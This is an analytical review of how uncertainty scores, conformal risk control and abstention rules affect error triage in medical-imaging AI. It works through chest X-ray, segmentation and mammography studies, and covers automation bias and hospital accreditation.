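A maximum error rate can be worthless for a rare finding. Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, used 122,830 chest X-rays, of which about 2% show consolidation, an area of lung filled with fluid or other material. A model that always answers "no consolidation" is wrong on only 2% of these images. It meets a 5% target without rejecting anything, and it misses every patient with the finding. For this reason Castro, da Silva and Silva (2025), in *Efficient Methods for Selective Classification under Balanced Error Rate*, consider plain accuracy unsuitable when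 one class is much rarer than the other. They work with the balanced error rate:

balanced error = ½ × (share of diseased patients missed + share of healthy patients wrongly flagged)

The model that always answers "no" has a balanced error of 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

### How the error rate changes the value of a flag

Suppose a score, at some threshold, catches 60% of errors and flags 20% of correct outputs. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases from each of two models, one that makes 50 errors and one that makes 10.

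| Errors in 1,000 cases | Cases flagged | Errors among them | Cases accepted | Errors among them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 220 | 30 (13.6%) | 780 | 20 (2.6%) |
| 10 | 204 | 6 (2.9%) | 796 | 4 (0.5%) |

Reviewers have nearly the same workload in both rows because most flagged outputs are correct. But they find an error in about 1 in 7 flagged cases with the first model and 1 in 34 with the second, so the same check looks worse when the model is better.

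The two models also need different thresholds. If the target is at most 1% errors among accepted cases, the second model meets it without rejecting any cases, so the hospital could review only the few outputs with the lowest scores. The first model misses the target even after 220 reviews, so it needs a stricter threshold.

### Labelled cases from the hospital itself

A threshold usually performs better on the cases used to tune it than on new ones. The hospital therefore needs its own labelled cases to set the threshold, which were not used to train the model or the score, and a separate set to check the result.

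The number of errors in the set matters more than the number of cases when estimating what share of errors the score catches. If the score catches 6 of 10 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 26% to 88%. If it catches 30 of 50, the interval is about 45% to 74%. For a model that errs in 1% of cases, collecting 50 errors takes about 5,000 cases, and experts would have to label every case.

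A hospital can set the threshold for a reading-time target from past scores alone, without labels, but this doesn't show how many errors remain.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal methods use labelled cases to choose a threshold that comes with a statistical promise. Conformal risk control starts by giving each case a loss between 0 and a maximum *B*. For silent failures, the loss is 1 if the system accepts a wrong output and 0 otherwise, so *B* = 1. With *n* labelled cases, the hospital chooses the least cautious threshold for which

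*n* ÷ (*n* + 1) × measured risk + *B* ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ target

The measured risk is the average loss over the labelled cases. The second term adds one imaginary patient with the worst possible loss, as a margin for the next patient.

With 199 labelled cases and a target of 5%, the condition becomes (accepted errors + 1) ÷ 200 ≤ 0.05. The threshold can therefore allow at most 9 errors, or 4.5% of the cases. With 19 cases, it can allow no errors. With fewer than 19, no threshold satisfies the condition, and staff have to review every result.

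If the target is to catch a given share of errors, only cases that contain an error count towards *n*. To miss at most 10% of errors, a hospital needs at least 9 of them in its labelled set, and with only 9, the threshold must reject them all. At an error rate of 1%, finding 9 errors takes about 900 labelled cases.

The method also requires that a more cautious threshold never increases the loss. The error rate among accepted cases doesn't meet this requirement, because it rises when the threshold rejects one more correct output. The 5% in the example is therefore a share of all incoming cases, not of the accepted ones. If the system accepts 80% of cases, the error rate among those could be 6.25%.

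The guarantee applies only on average. If new cases come from the same population as the labelled ones, the expected loss is at most the target when averaged over all the labelled sets the hospital might have drawn, but it may be higher for the set the hospital actually drew. The guarantee also does not cover individual patients or subgroups. If 10% of patients have a metal implant and all the accepted errors occur among them, an overall risk of 5% means an error in half of the patients with implants. The guarantee does not apply at another hospital until staff there repeat the procedure on their own cases.

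### Separate thresholds for different kinds of segmentation error

*Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (Paul, Shovo and Lee, 2026) measures how much variation an average can hide. Its November 2026 system highlights the pixels of a finished mask that are probably wrong, so that a reviewer knows where to look. A second network estimates each pixel's chance of being wrong, and conformal risk control decides how many pixels to highlight. The loss is the share of an image's wrong pixels left outside the highlighted area, with a target of 20%.

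Most wrong pixels form thin slivers along the edge of the mask, where a reviewer who follows the outline would see them anyway. Errors further from the edge, such as a missed or falsely marked part of a lesion, are fewer and easier to overlook. Paul and colleagues therefore compared a single threshold for the whole image with two thresholds, one for the band within five pixels of the outline and one for everything else.

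| | Skin photographs, one threshold | Skin photographs, two thresholds | Breast ultrasound, one threshold | Breast ultrasound, two thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong pixels not highlighted, whole image | 18.1% | 19.0% | 17.9% | 18.8% |
| Near the outline | 13.7% | 18.8% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Elsewhere | 31.8% | 19.3% | 36.4% | 20.9% |
| Missed lesion areas at least partly highlighted | 72.2% | 81.8% | 61.1% | 76.3% |
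| Average share of the image highlighted | 9.8% | 11.4% | 15.1% | 20.0% |

The single threshold met its guarantee on both datasets but left about a third of the distant errors unmarked. Using two thresholds corrected this but highlighted more area, mostly in a minority of images. In one ultrasound image in 20, the highlights covered at least 38.5% of the picture. The figures for missed lesion areas are also generous, because an area counted as found once a tenth of it was highlighted. When Paul and colleagues required half, the two-threshold system found 53.7% of these areas in skin photographs and 46.9% in ultrasound.

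The 20.9% for ultrasound is slightly over the target, which can happen because the guarantee applies only to the average. Paul and colleagues reshuffled images between the calibration and test sets 500 times. The share of distant errors missed averaged 19.3% for ultrasound and 19.4% for skin, but it exceeded 20% in 43% and 41% of the reshuffles, respectively. Without the margin for the next patient, the ultrasound average rose to 21.4%. The margin mattered more for ultrasound than for skin because only 49 ultrasound images in the original calibration set had distant errors, compared with 128 skin images.

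A stricter limit on unmarked errors requires reviewing more of each image. Paul and colleagues also set thresholds for each region so that, among images with errors in that region, at most 5% should have more than 20% of those errors unmarked. This required highlighting 23.7% of the average skin photograph and 38.6% of the average ultrasound image. They consider the ultrasound figure probably too high.

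Calibration cannot make up for a poor score. When a much simpler network estimated the errors, the system still met both targets on skin photographs, but it had to highlight 17.8% of the image instead of 11.4%. In one test image, the segmentation model missed a small lesion entirely and the error estimate there was low, so even the two-threshold system marked only part of the lesion. No clinicians used the highlights in the study, so it is unknown whether they save time or lead to more corrections.

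### A promise about pixels and an invented heart

The unit that a guarantee applies to also matters. Borden, Graham‐Knight and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification of U‐Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction*, studied a network that outlines the heart and lungs on CT scans for planning breast radiotherapy. Conformal prediction gives each pixel a set of possible labels instead of one. The software adds labels from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a limit, *Q*. If *Q* is 0.90 and a pixel has probabilities of 0.70 for heart, 0.25 for background and 0.05 for left lung, the set contains heart and background, and the software marks the pixel as uncertain.

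Borden and colleagues calibrated *Q* on the pixels of 2,407 slices so that the label set should include the right label for 90% of pixels. Removing the uncertain pixels changed the overlap with the clinicians' outlines by about 1% to 1.5%. On 3,409 of 11,860 slices where clinicians had outlined both lungs, the network outlined a heart where the clinicians had not. A 90% guarantee across pixels offers little protection against this, because most pixels in a slice are background or lie well inside an organ and are easy to label.

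When Borden and colleagues tightened the requirement from 90% towards 99.5%, false structures shrank faster than correct ones. The researchers therefore tested a rule that rejects any structure that shrinks faster than 90% of the correct ones do. By design, the rule also rejects a tenth of the correct structures.

| Structure | False structures rejected | Correct structures rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
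| Heart | 136 of 237 (57%) | 94 of 944 (10%) |
| Left lung | 324 of 448 (72%) | 130 of 1,296 (10%) |
| Right lung | 249 of 373 (67%) | 129 of 1,290 (10%) |

Borden and colleagues count the heart result as a net reduction of 42 errors, which treats an invented outline and a lost one as equally bad. That is hard to defend in radiotherapy, because a reviewer can quickly delete an extra outline, whereas a missing one could expose the heart to too much radiation. The rule makes more sense for flagging outlines for review than for deleting them automatically. It would raise 230 flags on hearts, 59% of them justified.

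This second threshold has no conformal guarantee, and the researchers chose and evaluated it on the same predictions. They say it needs validation on independent data. Some of the hearts counted as false may be real, because whether clinicians outlined the heart depended partly on which breast they were treating, and the practice changed over the years.

### Abstaining separately for each finding

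A chest X-ray can show an obvious pleural effusion and a doubtful consolidation. Rejecting the whole image discards the clear answer, so a system can withhold only the doubtful one. At the end of November 2026, *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) reported on such a system. Its developers, Aperstein and colleagues, had described it in *Scientific Reports*, after first releasing the study as a preprint in September 2025.

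The network gives a probability for each of four findings, and the score is the entropy of that probability. The developers tried thresholds between the 75th and 95th percentiles of entropy among correctly classified training cases. They kept the one that gave the best diagnostic AUROC among accepted cases without exceeding a cap on rejections, set at 25% by default. The preprint reports how often the system then withheld each finding in three public collections.

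| Collection | Enlarged heart | Pleural effusion | Fluid in the lungs | Consolidation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIMIC-CXR | 2.9% | 3.0% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| PadChest | 15.5% | 36.0% | 15.0% | 25.1% |
| NIH | 25.2% | 45.7% | 29.4% | 43.0% |

Half of the twelve rates exceed 25%, though two do so only slightly. So a cap that holds on calibration data does not guarantee the later workload. The thresholds also differ a good deal. For effusion in MIMIC-CXR, the limit of 0.69 is so close to the maximum entropy that the system withholds only predictions with probabilities between about 0.46 and 0.54. For an enlarged heart in PadChest, the limit is 0.58, and the system withholds all predictions with probabilities between about 0.27 and 0.73.

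Rejecting more answers did not always help. For consolidation in the NIH collection, the system withheld 43% of its answers, and the AUROC of the rest fell from 0.733 to 0.680. The preprint also describes a rule that accepts a whole image if the network is confident about at least one finding. Under this rule, an image would be accepted if the network was confident that there was no fluid in the lungs, even if it was very uncertain about an effusion.

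The later version abstains on individual findings and measures performance by balanced accuracy, which is 1 minus the balanced error. ApartsinProjects' *Selective Multipathology Chest X-Ray Classification via Rejection Mechanisms (R3)* (2026), the developers' summary of their revised manuscript, reports that balanced accuracy on 11,212 NIH images rose by 0.04 to 0.09 when the system answered 70% of the time. It also reports a benefit in the other two collections and with a separately trained model. Yesil gives the NIH gain as 0.07 to 0.09, possibly because the numbers changed in a later revision.

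If a model checks each image for four findings and answers 70% of the time for each, the share of images that still need a radiologist depends on how much the rejections overlap. If the model rejects the same images for all four findings, 30% of images need a radiologist. If the rejections are independent, 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, do. A radiologist who opens an image to settle one finding will normally look at the rest of it too, so the reading time saved also depends on this overlap.

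### Rechecking after a change

The error rate among accepted cases can rise even if the score performs as well as before. In the earlier example, the score catches 60% of errors and flags 20% of correct outputs. If a new scanner raises the number of errors from 50 to 200 per 1,000 cases and those percentages stay the same, the score flags 280 cases and leaves 80 errors among the 720 accepted. The error rate among accepted cases rises from 2.6% to 11.1%.

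In practice the score usually gets worse as well. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, published in April, tested this with a network that outlines blood vessels in retinal photographs. The system defers single pixels to a human reviewer, using thresholds chosen on four validation images. Maganti compared three rules:

- one fixed uncertainty threshold for all images
- a threshold for each image that defers a fixed share of its pixels
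- a fixed threshold on uncertainty × (1 − *c*), where *c* = 2 × |*p* − 0.5| and *p* is the probability of a vessel

The third rule gives higher scores to borderline pixels, where *p* is near 0.5. With an uncertainty of 0.05, a pixel scores 0.048 if *p* is 0.52 but only 0.008 if *p* is 0.92. On ordinary images, with uncertainty measured by flipping and rotating the photograph, this rule deferred 12.1% of pixels and lowered the error rate among accepted pixels from 6.4% to 2.9%. The second rule lowered it to 1.3% but deferred 25% of pixels.

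Maganti then added noise and blur to the photographs, and in the strong version also reduced their resolution. The last column shows how much deferral under the second rule lowered the error rate among accepted pixels.

| Images | Dice score | AUROC of the uncertainty score | Reduction in error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 0.764 | 0.765 | 45.6% |
| Mild change | 0.517 | 0.648 | 7.9% |
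| Strong change | 0.186 | 0.655 | 25.0% |

Under the strong change, the Dice score fell by 75% and the AUROC by 14%, so Maganti concludes that uncertainty degrades more slowly than segmentation. This comparison understates the decline in the uncertainty score, because an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC's margin above 0.5 shrank by 42%. The mild change is more worrying for a hospital, because deferral lost most of its benefit on images that still looked fairly normal.

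Real differences between collections reduced performance less. On two other public sets of retinal photographs, the Dice score dropped from 0.791 to about 0.73, but the AUROC fell only from 0.850 to 0.846 and 0.835. These figures are rough because the three test sets have only 20 to 28 images each.

Maganti suggests measuring the AUROC on a small labelled sample at each new site, and flagging whole images instead of pixels if it falls below about 0.70. The study did not test that limit. Another warning sign, which needs no labels, is a rise in the share of cases flagged, such as the increase from 22% to 28% in the scanner example. This works only with a fixed threshold, because a rule that defers the worst quarter of the pixels will always defer a quarter, even if the whole outline is useless.

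Local recalibration can restore a conformal guarantee. Paul and colleagues applied their skin thresholds unchanged to 200 photographs from another collection, where the system left 26.2% of distant errors unmarked instead of the intended 20%. They then recalibrated on 100 of the new photographs and tested on the other 100, repeating this with 100 random splits. The average share of distant errors left unmarked fell to 19.3%, and the highlighted area grew from 13.9% to 16.2% of the image. They also cite a study of CT scans in which thresholds set for each organ at one site failed for most organs at another.

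A software update also calls for resetting the threshold, because a new model makes different mistakes. When Paul and colleagues replaced their segmentation network but kept the old error estimator, new thresholds brought missed errors back to the target. The system then highlighted 12.6% of each skin photograph, compared with 10.3% when they also retrained the estimator on the new network's mistakes.

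Recalibration changes only the threshold, so it does little to catch errors that receive safe scores. In retinal photographs, these are mainly thin vessels that the network labels as background with high confidence. A threshold strict enough to catch them would also defer much of the true background.

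## What the scores change in clinical reading

A quality score that finds errors on stored images helps patients only if someone acts on it correctly. Most tests of these scores are simulations. Researchers apply the score to past cases with known outcomes and calculate what would have happened, based on assumptions about how radiologists would respond. Fang and colleagues, for instance, assumed that a radiologist who rechecks a flagged brain scan always reads it correctly.

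Instead of relying on that assumption, a reader study has radiologists read selected cases with and without the score. The radiologists know it is a test, and the cases usually include far more disease than a clinic would see. Prospective use, in which the score affects the care of current patients, gives the strongest evidence but is much rarer. The eye-screening programmes in Navarre and Thailand provide some prospective evidence for image-quality checks. For scores on the AI's diagnosis, the evidence from mammography includes a large Dutch simulation and a reader study from late 2026.

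### Letting AI decide the exams it is certain about

The idea of giving AI only part of the reading is older than the Dutch study. In 2022 Leibig and colleagues simulated it on German screening mammograms, with AI deciding the cases it was confident about and a radiologist reading the rest. CoDoC, a system that Google researchers described in 2023, also takes the clinician's accuracy into account. It uses past cases to find the AI scores at which clinicians were right more often than the AI, and defers new cases with those scores to a clinician.

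In the Dutch screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram and recall a woman for further tests if they find something suspicious. Verboom, Kroes and colleagues simulated an arrangement with fewer readings by radiologists, using 41,469 exams of 15,522 women from the programme in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes the rule. The AI gives each exam a probability of malignancy and an uncertainty score. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, two radiologists read the exam as usual. Otherwise the AI decides alone, recalling the woman if the probability is above a second threshold and reporting a normal result if it is below.

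*AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, a summary of the study, describes a non-commercial model in which one network finds suspicious regions and another estimates the chance that each is malignant. The software combines these estimates into an exam score from 1 to 100. The researchers tried eight uncertainty measures, some from Monte Carlo dropout and others directly from the output probability. Each measure used either the most suspicious region or all regions.

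They set both thresholds using data from half of the women. They aimed to send radiologists as few exams as possible while finding at least as many cancers as double reading, with no more recalls. Three of the eight measures made this possible. The best was the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region. The simpler measures did at least as well as those that needed more computing. The table shows results for the other half of the women.

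| Strategy | Exams that radiologists read | Recalls per 1,000 exams | Cancers found per 1,000 exams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Double reading of every exam | 100% | 23.9 | 6.7 |
| AI decides when certain | 61.9% | 23.6 | 6.6 |
| Double reading of the highest AI scores only | 91.1% | Similar to double reading | Similar to double reading |
| AI decides every exam | 0% | 52.8 | Similar to double reading |

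Overall, the AI detected 61.6% of cancers at the same specificity as double reading, while the radiologists detected 72.3%, according to AJMC's *AI Assisted Mammogram Readings Reduce Radiologist Workload Maintain Performance*. The workload saving came from identifying the exams on which the AI performed well. Its diagnostic AUROC was 0.96 on exams with certain predictions and 0.87 on the rest. On the exams with certain predictions, it detected 85.4% of cancers, close to the radiologists' 88.9%.

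The press release also states that AI alone would decide to recall "19% of women". This must mean 19% of the women recalled, as AJMC puts it, because the overall recall rate is about 2.4%. Out of 1,000 women, AI alone would recall four or five. It would also give roughly 375 women a normal result without any radiologist seeing their images, which is a much bigger change to the programme.

Most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, as Verboom acknowledges. AJMC's *AI Assisted Mammography Practical Applications* quotes an alternative from the study, which is to let AI decide alone only on low scores with high certainty. Radiologists would then also read the exams that AI would otherwise have recalled on its own. This would add little work, raising the share of exams they read from 61.9% to about 62.4%, but they might dismiss some cancers that AI alone would have recalled.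 Some women would also still get a normal result from software alone, even if they object to that.

### The cancers that AI would have cleared

AI would have cleared, with high confidence, one woman whose cancer the screening programme had found. She was 52 and had calcifications in her right breast. The first radiologist scored the breast as normal, the second as suspicious, and an arbitration reading led to her recall. She was diagnosed with ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer confined to the milk ducts.

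Her exam had an uncertainty of 0.57. RSNA shows two other cancers with values of 0.86 and 0.98, which counted as uncertain and would have gone to radiologists. Values this close to 1 imply that the uncertainty is entropy calculated with base-2 logarithms. On that scale, 0.57 means the AI gave the most suspicious region about a 13% chance of being malignant, yet the exam counted as certain. In this study, "certain" means the probability was far enough from 50% for the uncertainty to fall below the threshold, which is a weaker claim than most patients would take it to be.

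One missed cancer is too few to give a reliable rate. Double reading found about 139 cancers in the test half, and missing one of them is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 4%. In a programme that screens a million women, that would mean anywhere from almost no missed cancers to around 270.

The count also leaves out cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. The published rates imply about 77 cancers among the exams the AI was certain about. At the radiologists' specificity, the AI would miss about 11 of these and double reading would miss about 9. Most of the women with those missed cancers would probably get a normal result under either system, but under the hybrid strategy no radiologist would have read their exams.

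Some missed cancers appear as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a normal result. The dataset has 34, about 17 of them in the test half. AI could improve on double reading by confidently recalling some of these women, or remove the last chance of detection by confidently clearing them. RSNA does not state how many of these cancers the AI was certain about, and 17 would be too few to support firm conclusions. The 332 screen-detected cancers equal 8.0 per 1,000 exams, more than the 6.7 that double reading found, so some were presumably detected only at the next screening round.

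### Which exams go to radiologists

Younger women and women with dense breasts were more likely to have an uncertain result. Dense tissue and tumours both look white on a mammogram. These women would keep the double reading they have now, so the strategy does not put them at a direct disadvantage.

Cancer was no more common in the uncertain exams (8.6 per 1,000) than in the certain ones (9.8 per 1,000), and the difference was well within chance. AI would therefore decide on about four in ten of the cancers, and the exams it handled would not be lower-risk than the rest.

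Radiologists also made more mistakes on the exams the AI was uncertain about, Verboom told Allegretto in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. Deferring these exams to radiologists still makes sense, because the AI found fewer cancers in them than radiologists did at the same specificity. But a rule based only on the AI's uncertainty could send a case to someone who does worse than the AI, which is the problem CoDoC is designed to avoid.

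The workload figure is a share of exams, not of reading time. If exams the AI is certain about take a radiologist half as long as uncertain ones, removing 38.1% of the exams saves about 24% of the time. Radiologists might also read differently when they see only the exams the AI is uncertain about, and a simulation based on their past readings cannot measure this.

All the exams came from one screening unit and were taken on one manufacturer's machines. Verboom said in an interview with AJMC (2025) that the numbers would probably differ in other countries, since a single radiologist reads most mammograms in the United States. The software would replace one reading there instead of two.

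### Uncertainty compared with a plain risk score

The strongest argument for an uncertainty score is the gap between 61.9% and 91.1% in the table. Without the score, radiologists had to read nearly every exam to keep detection at its old level. But part of the gap may arise because the hybrid strategy also lets AI recall women. AI can then find cancers that the radiologists overlooked, which can make up for cancers it cleared. A rule that only clears low-risk exams can never find a cancer that double reading missed, so every cancer it clears lowers the detection rate.

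A Norwegian simulation reduced human reading much more, using a risk score alone. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses its results on 30,724 exams with tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that images the breast in thin layers. Sending only the exams with high AI scores to a radiologist for a second read could cut human reading by about 70%, but would miss 2.7% of screen-detected cancers. The Dutch researchers required detection to stay at the level of double reading, so they would not have accepted that loss.

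The images and models also differ, so the two studies do not show which score is better. A fair comparison would test both scores on the same exams, with the same ability to trigger recalls and the same limit on missed cancers.

### Marking AI advice as reliable or uncertain

Software can show radiologists how far to trust its advice instead of taking exams away from them. Kim, Bahl and colleagues tested this for mammography and presented the results at the Radiological Society's conference, which ended on December 3, 2026. The software sorts its results into three zones, as Hall (2026) explains in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram Interpretation?* A positive AI result is reliable in the rule-in zone, and a negative one is reliable in the rule-out zone. In the uncertain zone, the software suggests that radiologists rely on their own judgement.

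| How radiologists read | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| With standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| With AI and reliability zones | 95% | 94.6% |

Negative predictive value is the share of normal results that are correct. Specificity, positive predictive value (the share of positive results that are correct), and overall AUROC did not differ significantly.

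Hall gives the top sensitivity as 95% in the text but 93% in the opening summary, and Hall's *Diagnostic Imaging's Weekly Scan* (2026) has both figures again. The other results favour 95%. For any group of readings,

correct normal results ÷ cancers = (1 − sensitivity) × NPV ÷ (1 − NPV)

where NPV is the negative predictive value. This ratio is 0.76 for reading without AI. With the zones it is 0.88 if sensitivity was 95% and 1.23 if it was 93%. On the same cases, the lower figure would mean that radiologists correctly cleared about 60% more healthy women than they did unaided, which is hard to square with no significant difference in specificity. The calculation is approximate because the published figures are averages over readers.

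The report does not give the number of readers or cases. The three sensitivities equal 37/60, 44/60 and 57/60, as they would if three radiologists had each read 20 cancers, so the test may have been very small. A small test would also explain why AUROC did not rise significantly, although a gain of 33 percentage points in sensitivity at similar specificity should raise it. Bahl says larger reader studies are needed.

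An increase in sensitivity to 95% is possible only if few of the cancers are in the uncertain zone. Radiologists are supposed to ignore the AI in that zone, so their sensitivity there should be about what it was without help. Suppose they found 61.7% of the cancers in that zone and every cancer in the other two. Overall sensitivity could then reach 95% only if the uncertain zone held no more than 13% of the cancers. In the Dutch simulation, about 59% of the cancers were on uncertain exams. A screening programme with a proportion that high would gain much less.

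The predictive values need the same caution. Without AI, a third of the women whom the radiologists cleared had cancer, so the test set must have contained a very high share of cancers. If 9 in 1,000 women have cancer and specificity is 75%, raising sensitivity from 61.7% to 95% raises the negative predictive value only from 99.5% to 99.9%. The extra cancers found would matter a great deal, but the reported rise in negative predictive value from 66.4% to 94.6% reflects the makeup of the test set more than the change to expect in a clinic.

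### When the AI misses a cancer and shows no doubt

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer without enough checking. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, measured it in ten readers from the English screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They first read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, while cameras tracked their eyes, they read the same cases with a commercial Lunit product that marked any region with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100.

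The researchers chose the cases to include many AI errors, and the AI missed the cancer in 14 of them. On these 14, the median reader's sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it, or 10 cancers found compared with 5 or 6. Readers also fixed their gaze slightly less often with AI, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47.

False alarms did less harm. Specificity rose from 21% to 39% for the 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram that six of the ten readers wanted to recall without AI and only two with it, even though the AI had marked three regions. The AI's highest score on that mammogram was 35%, which may have been low enough to reassure them. However, marks slowed the readers down. The median reading took 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more.

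The size of the drop is uncertain because the readers always used AI in the second round and had little experience with the product. The AI also missed 14 of 40 cancers, which is worse than one they would use in practice. But a drop of this kind would matter even with a better AI. If an AI misses 15% of cancers and readers find 32 percentage points fewer of those, overall sensitivity falls by 4.8 points. The AI would have to raise sensitivity on the other 85% by 5.6 points to offset this loss.

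In an eye-tracking study that RSNA describes, Gommers found that AI marks drew radiologists to the relevant areas and improved their performance. Gommers considered the risk from wrong advice relatively low, since AI can read mammograms as well as radiologists do. That argument is about how often the AI is wrong and doesn't address what happens to the patient when it is, which is the subject of Taib's experiment.

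In Imaging Technology News (2023), Dratsch, who had studied automation bias in mammography, suggested showing users the AI's confidence levels as a safeguard, along with explaining the system's reasoning and making sure users feel accountable for their decisions. Confidence levels could help when the AI misses a cancer but reports low confidence, because the reader then knows to search without it. When the AI misses a cancer with high confidence, the score gives the reader another reason to stop looking. The 52-year-old woman in the Dutch study would have been such a case.

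Taib's figures suggest that a score that misses most of the AI's dangerous errors could leave patients worse off than no score. Suppose a warning restores readers' sensitivity to its unaided level of 71%, and the score flags 60% of the cancers the AI misses. Even if readers overlooked every unflagged one, they would find 0.60 × 71% = 43% of the missed cancers, slightly more than the 39% they found with plain AI. Now suppose the score flags only 19%, the share of missed bleeds that the brain-bleed monitor flagged. The flagged cancers then contribute 13 points, and readers do worse than with plain AI if their sensitivity on the rest drops from 39% to below about 31%.

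No measurement establishes how much a "reliable" label would lower readers' attention. Kim and Bahl's study could provide one if it reported the cancers in the rule-out zone separately, but Hall gives only overall results. A larger study should include enough of these cases to measure them, since they would be extremely rare in a random sample of mammograms.

### Trials in screening programmes

Large prospective trials of AI in breast screening test other ways of dividing the work. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, AI read the mammograms first. *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026) reports 44% less reading, 29% more cancers found and no increase in false alarms. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a British trial that is enrolling 700,000 women at 30 sites to test whether software can replace the second human reader.

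Trials like these can show whether screening with AI finds more cancers than screening without it, but not how much an uncertainty score contributes. That would require comparing the same AI with and without the score. Verboom told Allegretto that the Dutch team is planning a prospective study of its strategy. The study will need to be large, because the simulation lost only one cancer in more than 20,000 exams.

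### What accreditation asks of hospitals

On December 1, 2026, the American College of Radiology (ACR) launched an accreditation programme for facilities that use AI, with ten pilot sites due to start in early 2027. According to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026), the programme will assess how a facility governs its AI, protects data, connects each product to its other systems, tests products locally before accepting them, trains staff and monitors performance afterwards. Each facility must also keep a list of the AI it uses. According to an earlier report, Becker's Hospital Review's *American College of Radiology to establish AI accreditation program*, the college's council was expected to approve the programme in spring 2027.

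The listed items cover how a facility runs its AI and how well each product performs over time. None is a quality score for each case, so a product that returns only a yes or no could apparently satisfy them. Local testing could at least show whether a threshold set elsewhere works on a hospital's own patients.

The programme builds on a practice guideline that the college's council approved earlier in 2026. For monitoring, ACR runs a registry called Assess-AI, which collects AI results, patient demographics, exam details and information from the radiologist's report. Facilities can compare a product's performance with that of other sites using AI for the same purpose. The registry covers brain bleeds, pneumothorax and pleural effusion, among other findings. Like the report-comparison system of Flanders and colleagues, it does not warn radiologists about the scan they are reading. ACR's catalogue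 of cleared products now also includes a calculator that predicts a product's errors from how common the disease is among a practice's patients. For the brain-bleed monitor, whether a flag was likely to be right depended on that frequency.

In an editorial on Taib's study, Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, recommends that each institution should check its AI more directly by regularly testing it on a separate set of cases representing its own patients (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). Clauser worries that radiologists used to a good product may not notice when an update to the software or the mammography machine makes the AI worse.

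In an interview with Hall (2026) in *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*, Kottler, the chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, proposes adding a step to the cheaper method of comparing AI results with finished reports. Radiologists would reread a sample of the cases in which the AI and the report agreed and a sample of those in which they differed. This could uncover findings that both the AI and the original radiologist missed.

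Finding rare errors requires a large sample of agreed cases. If one in 200 agreed negative results contains a missed finding, a sample of 200 has a 37% chance of including none. A sample needs about 600 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Even then, the second reader may miss the same faint abnormality as the first.
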